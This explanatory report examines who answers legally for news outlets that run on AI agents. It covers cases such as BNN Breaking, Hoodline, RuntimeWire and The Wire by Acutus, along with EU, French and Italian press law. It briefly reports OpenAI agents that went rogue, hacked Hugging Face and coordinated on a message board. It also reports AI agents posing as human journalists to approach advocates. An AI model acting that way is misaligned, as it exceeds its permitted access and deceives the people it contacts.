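# Who is editor of record when a media outlet runs entirely on an autonomous agent

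## What is an editor of record, and what is the post for?

An editor of record is the person whom the law or the public can hold to account for what a news outlet publishes. The phrase is descriptive, and statutes use other terms, which vary by country. But press law, broadcasting law and the law of defamation (false statements that damage a reputation) developed around newspapers and stations where an identifiable person decided what went out. Some news sites now run on AI software that picks the subjects, writes the articles and publishes them without anyone reading them first. Whether such a site has an editor of record, and who it might be, depends partly on what the post is for.

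An early example of the problem involved Dave Fanning, an Irish DJ and talk-show host. Hill and Hsu reported in the New York Times in 2024 that BNN Breaking, a news site based in Hong Kong, had put Fanning's photograph on a story about an unnamed Irish broadcaster facing trial over alleged sexual misconduct. Fanning was not that broadcaster. According to a BNN employee, the site had used an AI chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's article. MSN, Microsoft's web portal, promoted the story, and for hours it appeared on the default homepage of anyone in Ireland who used Microsoft's browser. Fanning's lawyers contacted BNN but never got a reply. The story disappeared a day after it ran. In January 2024 Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft for defamation in the High Court of Ireland, and BNN responded with a new article accusing him of "desperate tactics in money hustling lawsuit".

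Angry readers wrote to Kasturi Chakraborty, the journalist in India named in the byline. One emailed her that she should be utterly ashamed of herself. By her account, AI had generated the story and the system had attached her name to it at random.

BNN still had staff, who fed other outlets' articles into the tool. If the software found the articles and posted its own versions without any staff, the person in the photograph would have even fewer people to write to.

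### Three jobs under one title

The title of editor covers three jobs. The first is to decide which items the outlet publishes and in what form. The second is to be the person a court, regulator or prosecutor can proceed against when an item breaks the law. The third is to receive and investigate complaints, and to correct or withdraw what was wrong.

At a traditional newspaper one person did all of this, at least in form. The editor did not read every line, but the people who did worked on the editor's authority, and the editor could overrule them. Staffed outlets still work this way. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to a real person. Ken Fisher, the editor in chief, retracted the article in full and acknowledged a "serious failure of our standards", according to MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry*.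 The retraction notice, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), reported that a review of recent work had found no further cases.

The post mainly gives someone harmed by a story a person to complain to, and it gives the editor a reason to be careful before publication, because an apology or a damages award may follow. The incentive to be careful probably matters more, because it also affects the stories that never run.

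None of this guarantees a quick or gracious correction. The agency that runs New Orleans's 911 service spent several days in August 2026 demanding that the Shreveport Times, a conventional newspaper, retract or change an article about the agency's alleged plans for AI. But the agency had someone to press, and by its own account in the Orleans Parish Communications District's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026), the paper's parent company agreed to major changes and an apology followed.

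Automation separates an editor's jobs, so that stories can be selected and published without anyone checking them. In 2024 Hoodline, a local-news site that publishes AI-written articles, reported that the district attorney of San Mateo County, California, was facing a murder charge. The district attorney's office had posted on X about charges against another man. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* explains that the software ran the name of the office's account together with the first words of the post, and so identified the district attorney as the accused. Simply looking up who held the office would have caught the mistake, but no one was there to do it.

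An editor's duty to correct errors can lapse separately from the other duties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts in two months, none of whom exists. EFF wrote to the contacts listed on the site and got no reply. Then, according to Techdirt's *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (2026), which republished the group's account, the site quoted a nonexistent EFF executive director. EFF did not establish that the site uses AI, so the episode is better evidence about unanswered messages than about agents. An earlier EFF post, from September 2025, described two other outlets. One ignored a message sent through its contact page and later misattributed a second statement to EFF. The other took its article down after EFF flagged it to an editor.

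A name on a masthead used to be decent evidence that such an editor existed, but it is now much weaker. PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026) summarized an investigation of the South Florida Standard, whose administrator said that all the names on it were random. The man behind it ran 17 similar sites. According to the investigators, a ten-dollar domain name and a text prompt are enough to produce a local news site with a masthead and invented reporters who have email addresses.

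### Agents, and four degrees of automation

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in a loop. Its operator gives it a standing goal and tools such as web search, a feed of police notices and a login to the site's publishing system. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or a preset limit is reached. A timer can restart the process every few minutes. An ordinary chatbot gives its text to a person, who decides whether to use it, but an agent with the publishing login can publish its text directly. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check the news and to manage the work.

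Outlets differ in how much of this a person sees. Four steps cover most of the range:

1. Approval. AI drafts, and a person reads and approves each item before publication.
2. Sampling. A person reads some items, and the rest go out unread.
3. Rules only. A person writes the instructions (permitted sources, forbidden topics, tone) and watches what happens after publication.
4. Unattended. The agent runs and no human looks, before or after.

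An outlet can slide down this scale without anyone deciding that it should. Hill and Hsu found that employees at BNN at first had to check each AI paraphrase for errors by hand. Then the tool began producing hundreds and even thousands of stories a day, more than the team could check. The founder, Gurbaksh Chahal, told one journalist to concentrate on stories with a significant number of readers, such as those that MSN republished. This meant choosing which stories to check after they were published, since a story has no readers before then. The Fanning story, which MSN carried, was the sort that this check should have caught, if the instruction was already in force when the story ran.

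An outlet's own claims are a poor guide to how it is edited. BNN's site promised rigorous checks on every piece of information. RuntimeWire, a technology news site that the entrepreneur Ryan Merket launched in May 2026, advertised "a human editor making the final call", but Ingram reported in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* that many of its articles go out automatically or with minimal oversight. By Merket's own figures, the site published 1,627 of the 71,796 stories written in 11 weeks, or about 21 of some 930 a day. One person could read the 21 published each day but not all 930, so software must be doing most of the rejecting, which is half of an editor's work in selecting stories.

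An autonomous outlet is one in which an agent selects, writes and publishes items without a human approving each one. The rules-only and unattended steps clearly fit this definition, and they raise the hardest legal questions. Sampling also fits where items go unread, because a person's review of one article does not protect the subject of another. Where a competent person actually examines every item before publication, the old arrangement survives and the AI is a drafting tool.

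### Whom a claimant can pursue

When nobody decided to publish a particular article, the person it harmed has to look for someone less directly involved to hold responsible. The table defines the possible roles, all familiar except "operator", and applies them to the BNN story. Its definitions are plain meanings, which particular statutes may narrow or broaden.

| Role | Who that is | In the BNN story |
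|---|---|---|
| Author | Whoever composes the words | An AI tool, under the name of a journalist who says she did not write it |
| Editor | Whoever decides whether and in what form an item appears | No identified person |
| Publisher | The person or company that issues the item to the public | BNN Breaking, then Microsoft through MSN |
| Owner | Whoever holds the business and takes its profits | Presumably Chahal, the founder |
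| Licensee | The person or company to which a regulator has granted permission to broadcast | None, as BNN was a website |
| Operator | The person or company that sets an agent running and controls its accounts, domain and budget | The nearest equivalent is BNN itself, which ran the tool |

The firm that built the underlying language model is normally none of these. It supplies a component and has no say in which stories run.

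At a one-person outlet, the owner, publisher and operator are the same individual, so one answer is simply to hold that person responsible. Techdirt reasoned similarly in the Hoodline case, blaming the site and the company that runs it and finding it "pretty clear who is at fault". That is hard to dispute as a moral judgement, and it may satisfy a court for some legal purposes. It is less adequate where a country's press law requires a named individual with real control over content, or where a claimant must prove what somebody knew at the time. It also assumes that the operator can be found and will respond to letters.

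### Editorial responsibility in EU law

Article 2(8) of the *European Media Freedom Act* (2024), an EU regulation that applies directly in all member states, gives a general definition of editorial responsibility. It means "the exercise of effective control" over both the choice of programmes or press publications and their organisation, for the purpose of providing a media service. The definition applies "regardless of the existence of liability under national law". This separates deciding what to publish from being liable for it, so a company can have editorial responsibility in the EU sense while national law holds someone else or no one liable.

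Article 2 does not define "effective control", and who counts as the editor of an autonomous outlet depends on what the term means. On one reading, control means actually choosing the items. Article 2(7) supports this reading by defining an editorial decision as one that is taken regularly and linked to the provider's day-to-day operation. The operator of an unattended site takes no such decisions. On the other reading, control is the power to determine what the service carries by setting its subjects and sources, removing articles or switching the agent off. The operator has that power even if they never check what the site publishes.

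The broader reading fits the rest of the text better. Under Article 2(2), a media service provider is "a natural or legal person". A legal person, meaning a company or similar body, cannot read articles itself, so it controls content through the people and procedures it puts in place, and an agent could be one such procedure. Recital 11, part of the explanatory preamble, is compatible with this reading. It concerns large online platforms, which use algorithms to organise content but do not exercise editorial responsibility over it. The platforms merely provide access to that content, whereas an autonomous outlet issues its own articles. Under the same recital, a platform that starts to exercise editorial control over a section of its service may be a media service provider for that section.

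Oddly, the narrow reading could also put the outlet outside the act. A media service, by definition, operates under the editorial responsibility of a provider. If the operator lacked that responsibility, the agent could not hold it instead, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. The outlet would then lose the act's protections, including the Article 4 ban on state interference in editorial decisions. An operator who wants to be treated as press therefore has a reason to accept the responsibility.

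The European Commission's 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)457*, defined an "editor" as one or more natural persons who take or supervise editorial decisions. The final act's list of definitions has no such entry. Recital 19 still describes journalists and editors as the main actors in producing trustworthy media content, but the Article 2 definitions do not require a human to make the choices, and a company with effective control is enough.

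### What an agent cannot do

An agent can take over deciding what to publish, and could take over much of the correcting, since software can read complaints and withdraw articles. But it cannot answer for what it publishes. It has no money to pay damages and no legal existence that would let a claimant name it as a defendant. Nor can anyone fine or jail it, so the prospect of a penalty cannot make it careful the way it makes an editor careful. An operator can instruct an agent to check its facts, but the motive for care is then the operator's fear of the consequences, which exists only if the operator has something to fear.

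Job titles do not change this. The Dissent, a San Francisco news site that Ingram also discusses, lists two editors, and both are agents. Tameez (2026), in *Who answers for an AI journalist?*, quoted the journalist Alberto Puliafito on a fictional reporter, "Dr." Aria Bloom. Bloom lost the doctorate and became an "AI Research Agent", but still, in Puliafito's words, "nobody in the room has a name on the door". Anyone who wants a person to answer for such an outlet has to look among the people who set the agent up, and those people may be able to say truthfully that they never saw the article.

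## How do outlets without human editors work, and who runs them?

Some people who set up news agents are easy to find. Ryan Merket, the founder of RuntimeWire, puts his own name on the site's articles and has published an account of the software that writes them. His account is detailed enough to show which decisions a person still makes when software does most of an editor's work. Other operators sign their articles with the names of invented reporters or leave them unsigned.

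### From source to story at RuntimeWire

In *How I Built RuntimeWire*, Merket (2026) wrote that one person and a few thousand lines of code run the whole site. He was betting that one person with the right automation could publish more than a newsroom. He did not claim the same about reporting, and thought that scoops requiring calls to fifteen people were still a job for humans.

The work starts with a program that looks every 30 seconds for sources due for a check and fetches anything new. The sources include RSS feeds (lists of new articles that software can read), web pages, and groups of accounts on social networks. Kate Knibbs's August 2026 article in the technology magazine WIRED also lists court databases, company filings and web forums. From X the program collects an author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts, because the first post alone rarely gives the context. It stores each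 item as an unpublished candidate with a rough guess at its category. At this stage Merket chooses which sources to monitor, and a story that none of them carries will not appear unless he supplies it himself.

An assignment-editor agent then chooses among the candidates. It takes up to 25 at a time and drops anything older than about 48 hours. A small, fast language model (OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, in May 2026) sorts the rest by type, removes duplicates and scores each one for newsworthiness, so a startup's new funding round ranks differently from a rehash of yesterday's press release. Merket wrote the model's instructions and tuned this agent more than any of the others. The system therefore reflects his idea of what counts as news, but the model makes the individual choices.

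Another agent, the reporter, drafts the article. Merket influences the wording mostly through settings. According to WIRED, these include tones of voice such as "Bloomberg" and "contrarian".

Other AI tools edit the draft and verify its facts. Merket told Kahn that the system holds a story if the evidence is thin, or if it cannot verify the account or attribute a central fact. He sets the standard, and the software applies it to each draft. A model that compares a draft with its sources can catch many errors, including invented quotations, but it has more trouble when the source itself is wrong. The server also checks the format of all the data passing through it, but not whether the content is true.

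The human role is hardest to pin down at publication. WIRED reported that Merket usually reads stories before they go out. When the agents judge that a story poses few legal risks, though, the AI editor publishes it immediately and Merket reads it afterwards. According to the site's ethics page, quoted in Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, "the pipeline starts and ends with people". For the low-risk stories, this is true only if the pipeline includes Merket's reading after publication.

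Sorting stories by risk is a sensible use of one person's time, since a routine report on a funding round is unlikely to seriously harm anyone. A story like the one Hoodline's software produced, which accused a district attorney of murder, would presumably reach Merket before publication. But the agents can assess risk only from their own drafts, so they can miss the risk created by their own mistakes. If a draft misquotes a founder about a rival, or names the wrong person as having left a company, it still looks like ordinary startup news and may be published without Merket reading it.

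The last step is distribution. The system translates the stories and turns some of them into podcast episodes and videos with artificial voices. It also posts to YouTube and X and emails a recap to subscribers. Merket chose the channels that the software publishes to. An error can spread through all of them before he has read the original, and correcting the web page does not change emails already sent.

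By August 2026 RuntimeWire had published nearly 2,000 stories and, Merket told WIRED, issued three corrections. This very low rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because corrections depend on somebody noticing the mistake. Gizmodo reported that the site announced about 118,000 article reads for one month. At about 21 new stories a day, that is fewer than 200 reads per new story. With so few readers, many errors could go unnoticed.

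### The scoop of August 2026

RuntimeWire became widely known for a story about OpenAI. At Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI gave new details of an incident in which its AI agents had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had discussed the attack with one another on a message board. RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference, but it published more than three hours before WIRED, whose reporter was among the quickest to write up the story.

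Merket found the story while scrolling through X. He told Gizmodo that he saw a photograph posted by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, with a QR code for the conference's live captions. He captured a transcript and submitted it to his system. The agents compared it with official material and existing records of the incident, and the article appeared about six minutes after he submitted the transcript.

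Automation explains the six minutes, but Merket spotted the photograph, realised that the captions were a source, and decided that the disclosure was news. RuntimeWire therefore had a human assignment editor on the story that made its name.

Its copyediting was weaker. WIRED found a typo in the subheading and an odd emphasis on the agents' rebuilding of the message board, when the more striking fact was that they had created one at all. Merket also says that he contacts the companies and people in his stories for comment before publication, but six minutes leaves little time for them to reply.

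Merket did not write the articles that carry his byline. He told Kahn that he uses his name because he answers for every story, and that if one is wrong or unfair "it is my problem to fix". In his view, editorial responsibility begins before an article exists, when someone builds the system, sets its standards and decides what it may publish automatically. His view is close to the broader reading of "effective control" in the European Media Freedom Act, under which an operator can control a service without choosing each item.

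Merket does use that control. He told WIRED that his agents had found some genuine scoops about startups by searching company websites, and that he had withdrawn the stories when the companies asked. The stories were accurate, but he took them down as a favour, "founder to founder". RuntimeWire therefore has a real person who can remove an article, which Dave Fanning did not find at BNN, but a traditional editor would have been expected to refuse the companies' requests.

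### Who reads the articles at other AI-native newsrooms

RuntimeWire is one of five outlets in Kahn's feature, which the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford first published in October 2026. Kahn interviewed five people behind such projects. She calls these outlets "AI-native", meaning that their founders built the workflow around AI from the start. Jindex.ai, a database created by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, had recorded about 30 of them worldwide.

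Abu-Fadel (2026) summarised the findings in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* and noted that the feature did not audit the outlets' accuracy. The summary itself shares its byline with an AI writer and lists Abu-Fadel as the human editor. The interviews are good evidence of how the operators divide the work, but much weaker evidence of how good the results are. They also cover only people willing to talk to a journalist, who are probably easier to hold to account than most operators.

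At Journal Métro in Montreal, Olivier Robichaud, the editor-in-chief and only human hire, still verifies every AI draft before publication. Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automatically publishes routine summaries of items from other sites' feeds but sends higher-stakes coverage to a person. Its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about town hall meetings from what he calls a "live AI reporter". He considers those drafts about 90% ready.

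Croatia's Moj Kraj covers more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources, far more than a small staff could follow. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, filters the drafts with a score that includes neutrality, and only 20 to 30 of about 100 a day pass. A filter like this keeps out a lot of poor material, but a calm, balanced account of something that never happened could still score well.

Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, leaves the most to software. Each morning two agents, one using an Anthropic model and the other an OpenAI model, gather news independently. The system filters what they find, selects the stories and writes them according to a public editorial charter. Separate AI verifiers then check the articles and can block publication. Finally, an AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. Emilio Salmeri, the publisher, sets the rules but does not select, read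 or approve any article before it appears.

To limit legal risk, Salmeri's charter bans all crime and court reporting, whereas Merket asks its agents to judge how dangerous each story is. The charter also prohibits medical advice, dosage information and anything that makes a minor identifiable. Banning a whole subject is crude and deprives readers of news they might reasonably expect from a general-news site, but the rule is harder to get wrong, because recognising a court report takes less judgement than estimating whether a particular report is defamatory. The ban would have ruled out BNN's story about Fanning.

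According to Abu-Fadel, readers can challenge an article and receive a response within 48 hours. Salmeri himself then decides whether to correct or withdraw it, on the principle that the system should not judge its own conduct. The site has published four corrections, one of them after the system misinterpreted a fact-check. Salmeri told Kahn that the system makes the decisions but that he bears the consequences.

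Redazione Zero has no human editor in the first sense of the word, because no person chooses the day's stories, but someone does correct mistakes and take the blame. Salmeri chose to keep those two jobs. The software doesn't require them, and another operator could run the same pipeline without a complaints address.

In an earlier study, *Journalism without journalists*, Fieiras Ceide, Fernández Lombao and Túñez López (2025) looked for outlets with even less human involvement. They searched open sources for media run almost entirely by AI and concluded that only two existed, Intar Radio and NewsGPT. The researchers, from the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain, interviewed one executive from each and compared the outlets' websites and content with those of traditional media.

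The study found that NewsGPT and Intar Radio both operated mostly autonomously and told the public that they used AI. NewsGPT checked information across sources well, though its long texts could read unnaturally. Intar Radio aimed to entertain and motivate, and did not try to be as rigorous. The main obstacles were the limited quality of synthetic voices, ethical problems and public acceptance. The study concluded that both outlets were filling market niches and were not trying to replace conventional media.

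The comparison was qualitative, so its favourable view of NewsGPT's accuracy is based on judgement rather than a measured error rate. The claim that only two such outlets existed depended on a demanding definition, and within a year Jindex.ai listed about 30 AI-native newsrooms under a looser one. Fieiras Ceide and colleagues raise a question from the researcher Javier Díaz-Noci's work on copyright: should the people who write an AI system's instructions take on authorship of the results, and responsibility for them? Merket and Salmeri have both volunteered for the responsibility, but many other operators have not.

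### Reporters who do not exist

Carrasco, one of the operators Knibbs interviewed, runs a site launched in March 2026. Unlike Merket, he keeps his name off the articles, and readers instead see invented journalists with distinct personalities. Bex Connolly covers City Hall and is "skeptical without being snide", while Sal Moreno, a "sports degenerate", reports on the Giants. The site mostly rewrites other outlets' news, and WIRED noted that its bots tend to mention their sources without linking to them. Carrasco said he was working on it.

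These names do less harm than BNN's practice of putting a real journalist's name on a story she had not written, because no real person receives the angry emails. But a reader with a complaint about City Hall coverage will probably write to Bex Connolly. Readers can identify Carrasco because he gave an interview, but the byline does not direct them to him or anyone else.

A news portal that covers the Italian province of Ferrara publishes news without employing human journalists. In July 2026 the local news site estense.com reported, in *Anche a Ferrara la giornalista virtuale che firma le notizie*, that the portal's Ferrara correspondent, "Martina Fogli", was an AI creation. Italy's national journalists' union, the FNSI, filed an official complaint about the matter with Agcom, the communications regulator.

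RunAgentRun, a site about practical AI, is more open about who runs it. Its case study *How We Built an Agent-Run News Site in 24 Hours* (2026) explains that one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, designed and built the site and then became its supervisor. A cheaper model does the daily work. The site promises that a human checks its weekly newsletter, but the case study's byline is "RAR Editor", a job title with no person named. Software does both the managing and the writing, and neither the supervisor nor the agent it supervises is a legal person.

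The Machine Herald bars humans from publishing directly. This may reassure readers who worry about an owner planting stories, but the site still has an owner, because somebody adopted the rule and could presumably repeal it or shut the site down.

### The Wire by Acutus

Unlike Merket, who signs his stories, and Carrasco, who credits stories to invented people, The Wire by Acutus had no bylines. The US site, which launched on December 29, 2025, also had no masthead or named editors and did not disclose who ran it. It called its output "expert-sourced journalism".

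The site came to light after Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email in April 2026 from a reporter called Michael Chen, who wanted to interview him about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only written questions, and the article already had a headline. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston (2026) concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that it had heard from Chen in February.

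Johnston ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and the remaining three articles as human-written. He also read the code the site sends to every visitor's browser. It contained parts of an internal editing screen, including a field for background information for the AI, a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer".

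The site's story database was also public, and it recorded each article's review. An AI reviewer scored drafts on criteria such as quote accuracy and source verification, flagged problems and proposed corrections. Someone, presumably a person at the editing screen, then marked each problem as resolved. The median time between resolving the first problem and the last was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds later. The AI reviewer's overall verdict was "needs_revision" for 42 of the 94 stories, and the site published all 42.

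The 44 seconds is only the time between the first and last clicks, so somebody could have read the article beforehand. The 42 overridden verdicts are stronger evidence of carelessness, although a reviewer might reasonably overrule an overly strict program on points of style. Whether such a process would satisfy a legal test of human review is a separate question.

The records also suggest that Acutus was less autonomous than press coverage of it implied. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* described a "fully automated pipeline". But the editing screen had a form for creating topics and a button for generating each draft, and a person apparently pressed another button to publish. Johnston suspected that people had also fed in some of the anonymous quotations, several of which came from Republican strategists. If he is right, Acutus had unnamed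 human editors who chose the subjects and approved the articles.

Johnston's suspicions about who they were rest on several connections. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. An Acutus article quoted Hynes as an expert without mentioning any relationship. Several subjects matched the interests of Novus's clients. One client, the drug manufacturers' association PhRMA, appeared in the internal source log of an article attacking an industry that PhRMA was lobbying against.

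Novus also lists Targeted Victory, a consulting firm, as a client. The firm's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) whose main funders are OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. About 15% of Acutus's articles covered AI, and Johnston read them as repeating the super PAC's arguments against regulation.

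The evidence connecting Acutus to Novus is fairly good, but the evidence connecting it to OpenAI is much weaker. A public relations firm has many clients, and nothing shows that OpenAI paid for the site. Johnston wrote that the super PAC "appears to be" funding it, and Futurism called the OpenAI links circumstantial. Johnston is also a participant in the dispute, having complained that an anonymous account targeted him with AI-generated posts. OpenAI did not answer Futurism's questions before publication, and Johnston's article records no reply from Hynes or Novus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported that by August both OpenAI and Leading the Future had distanced themselves from the site, which had published nothing new since the story broke.

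Plagiarism Today acknowledged that the denials might be true. Political money often passes through several firms, each of which can truthfully say it didn't know what the next one was doing. That would leave someone Acutus had defamed worse off than if they faced a careless editor. The site's operators made the ordinary editorial decisions while hiding behind an AI reporter and an anonymous website.

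### How many sites there are, and how anyone can tell

An autonomous site takes little money or time to set up. In June 2024, a reporter at 404 Media, a technology news outlet, set one up for $365.63. It used ChatGPT to rewrite other people's journalism and published 53 articles in one day, including an uncredited copy of one of the reporter's own stories. Two years later, RunAgentRun's agent built a site and started its publishing schedule in 24 hours.

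The best-known count of AI content farms comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard (2026) defined these farms as websites that mass-produce AI-generated and often inaccurate news to earn advertising revenue or spread propaganda. Its tracking page, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), listed 3,006 of them on March 17, 2026. Plagiarism Today gave a total of more than 3,700 in August, compared with 277 in June 2023.

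According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, Pangram's software flags websites where AI wrote a significant share of the content, and NewsGuard's analysts then review the results and remove false positives before sites are added to the list. The article also reported that the total had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Even at the lower rate, the total would have passed 3,700 by late May, so either growth has slowed since March or the figure reported in August was already a few months old.

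The Acutus result would stand even if the false-positive rate of Pangram's AI detector were well above the near-zero rate the company advertises. If the detector wrongly flagged one in twenty human-written articles, it would flag about five out of 94, but it classified about 65 of the 94 Acutus articles as fully AI-generated. The site's own code also suggested that AI was writing articles. The "partly AI-generated" category is less informative, because it could cover both a machine draft that a person rewrote and a human draft that a machine polished.

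In NewsGuard's second stage, analysts can remove human-written sites that the software flagged by mistake, but they do not see the sites it missed. The true number could therefore be much higher, and Plagiarism Today assumed that it was.

A bigger limitation for the question of editorship is that a detector examines an article's text, which does not show who approved it. Journal Métro's articles start as AI drafts, so a detector might well flag them even though Robichaud verifies every one. An unattended agent that republished human-written press releases could pass as human. NewsGuard's count shows that there is a large supply of machine-written news, much of it with little oversight, but not how many autonomous outlets exist. Nobody appears to have a reliable figure for that.

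It is also unclear how many people read these sites. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, told WIRED he was not yet sure there was much of an audience. But he and a colleague found that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude surfaced AI-written sources 16% of the time in a test covering four topics, so articles with few direct visitors may still reach readers through a chatbot's answers. Whoever runs Acutus seems to have had this in mind, since Johnston found files on the site that invited AI companies' programs to read it.

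### Typical failures

Some content farms begin as real newspapers or magazines. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, traced a network of sites to a little-known company that buys news outlets and turns them into AI-powered content mills. Readers have some reason to be suspicious of a new site with a strange name, but those who trusted an established title have no obvious way to learn that its former editors have gone. Anyone with a complaint may also struggle to find the business they need to contact, because it no longer has the name they know.

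Invented people are another common failure. News-USA Today quoted experts who did not exist, which it could have learned with one email to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It is hard to tell from the outside whether an AI system or a careless or dishonest person made them up.

Other writers also repeat errors of this kind. *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, a commentary on local news, carries an apology for relying on a story from The Editorial, apparently a fully AI-generated newsroom. The story about the chain did not seem to be real, and some of the newspapers that had supposedly closed still appeared to exist. The commentary's writer was the only person to issue a correction, and was left asking who was behind The Editorial.

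### Where the outlets stand

The table places the outlets on the four-step scale of approval, sampling, rules only and unattended. The placements rely mostly on what operators have told journalists and researchers, and some are approximate. No operator listed describes a site that nobody ever looks at, but an outsider would struggle to tell such a site from one whose owner reads the articles the next morning.

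| Outlet | Place on the scale | Who is named |
|---|---|---|
| Journal Métro | Approval | Olivier Robichaud, editor-in-chief |
| Tucson Daily Brief | Approval for higher-stakes stories, rules only for routine summaries | Nicholas De Leon, founder |
| The Wire by Acutus | Approval in form, with signs of very hasty review | Nobody |
| RuntimeWire | Sampling: low-risk stories go out before Merket reads them | Ryan Merket, on the byline |
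| Moj Kraj | Rules only, if the score alone decides what appears | Tihomir Jauk, developer |
| Redazione Zero | Rules only, with a human deciding on corrections | Emilio Salmeri, publisher |
| Carrasco's site | Apparently rules only | Invented reporters; Carrasco identified himself to WIRED |
| RunAgentRun | Apparently rules only, except for a newsletter that a human checks | "RAR Editor" |
| NewsGPT | Roughly rules only | Deon Schwabsky, chief technology officer, in the Santiago study |
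| Intar Radio | Roughly rules only | Eduardo Brey, chief executive, in the Santiago study |
| The portal with "Martina Fogli" | No human journalists; oversight unknown | An invented correspondent |

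## Can an AI agent be the responsible editor that press law requires?

Ryan Merket signs RuntimeWire's articles by choice, because no American law requires the site to have an editor. Press laws in many other countries require an outlet to have a responsible editor, a named individual who answers in court for its content.

An AI agent cannot be the responsible editor in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, India or China. Their laws either set conditions that only a human can meet or are written as if the editor is human. They are less clear about which human is the responsible editor when no human edits, and whether that person has to read anything.

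Suppose an engineer builds a local news site, owns the domain, and pays for the hosting and the language model. The agent does everything else, and the engineer never reads the articles. The site falsely reports that a named pharmacist has been selling stolen medicines. The engineer is an adult citizen of whichever country is under discussion, lives there, and runs the site without a company.

### The straw editor

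The post of responsible editor began as a way to give prosecutors someone to punish when they could not identify an article's writer, since nineteenth-century newspapers often left articles unsigned. A French law of 1828 required papers to have a responsible manager, the *gérant*, and the press law of 1881 kept the post. The 1881 law's original wording, reproduced in Project Gutenberg's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la Liberté de la Presse* (2022), required the *gérant* to be French, an adult and in possession of civil rights, but it did not require any knowledge of journalism.

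Newspapers soon hired men who met the conditions and would take the risk for a wage. Germans called such a man a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", because his main duty was to sit in prison so that the paper's actual editors could keep working. Such a straw editor has the title of responsible editor but no real control over content.

Italy's version dates from 1848, when the Albertine Edict on the press created the *gerente responsabile*. In a case that Italy's constitutional court decided in 1982, the defence traced the modern responsible director to this figure. It argued that the law still had a structure that predated the large daily newspaper and was designed to ensure that a specific person could always be held responsible. The criticism was that one director could not realistically check everything in a big paper. A site that publishes hundreds of articles a day has the same problem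 on a larger scale.

France and Sweden responded to straw editors differently. France tied the post to ownership in 1944 so that a proprietor could no longer hire a substitute. The subject came up again in the 1983–84 press bill, and the Sénat report on that bill has chapters on banning front men and on the publication director's responsibility. Sweden lets the owner appoint someone else but makes the owner liable if the appointment is a sham.

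The engineer in the example could delete the story about the pharmacist or switch off the agent at any time, unlike the old straw editor (*Sitzredakteur*), who had no power over the paper. The engineer has control but does not use it, and the national laws treat such neglect quite differently.

### France: the owner is already the director

The *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse* (Legifrance, 2018) still governs the French press. As consolidated in February 2018, it requires every press publication to have a publication director (*directeur de la publication*). If an individual owns the publishing business or holds a majority of its capital or votes, Article 6 makes that individual the director. Otherwise, the director is normally the company's legal representative. The director must be an adult with full civil rights, although a paper produced by volunteers may appoint someone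 as young as sixteen.

The paper must print the director's name in every copy. The director of a daily has three days to publish a reply from anyone the paper has named. If a paper has no proper director, the court can fine the owner, and fine them again for each issue that appears before the paper complies.

None of this requires the director to edit. A separate press law of 1986 requires each issue to name both the publication director and the head of the newsroom, according to a table in a later Sénat report. French law therefore allows for the possibility that one person answers for a newspaper and another edits it.

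For press offences such as defamation, Article 42 sets a fixed order, known as cascade liability, for who is liable as the principal offender. The director or publisher comes first. If there is none, the author is liable, then the printer, then those who sell or distribute the paper or put up its posters. When prosecutors charge the director, they charge the author as an accomplice. Article 43-1 excludes corporate criminal liability for these offences, so a prosecution needs a human defendant. Under Article 44, however, the paper's owner is responsible for any damages.

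A cascade of responsibility can also start with the author. Under the Belgian constitution, a known author who lives in Belgium shields the publisher, printer and distributor from liability. An article written by an agent has no author in this sense, so responsibility would pass to the publisher.

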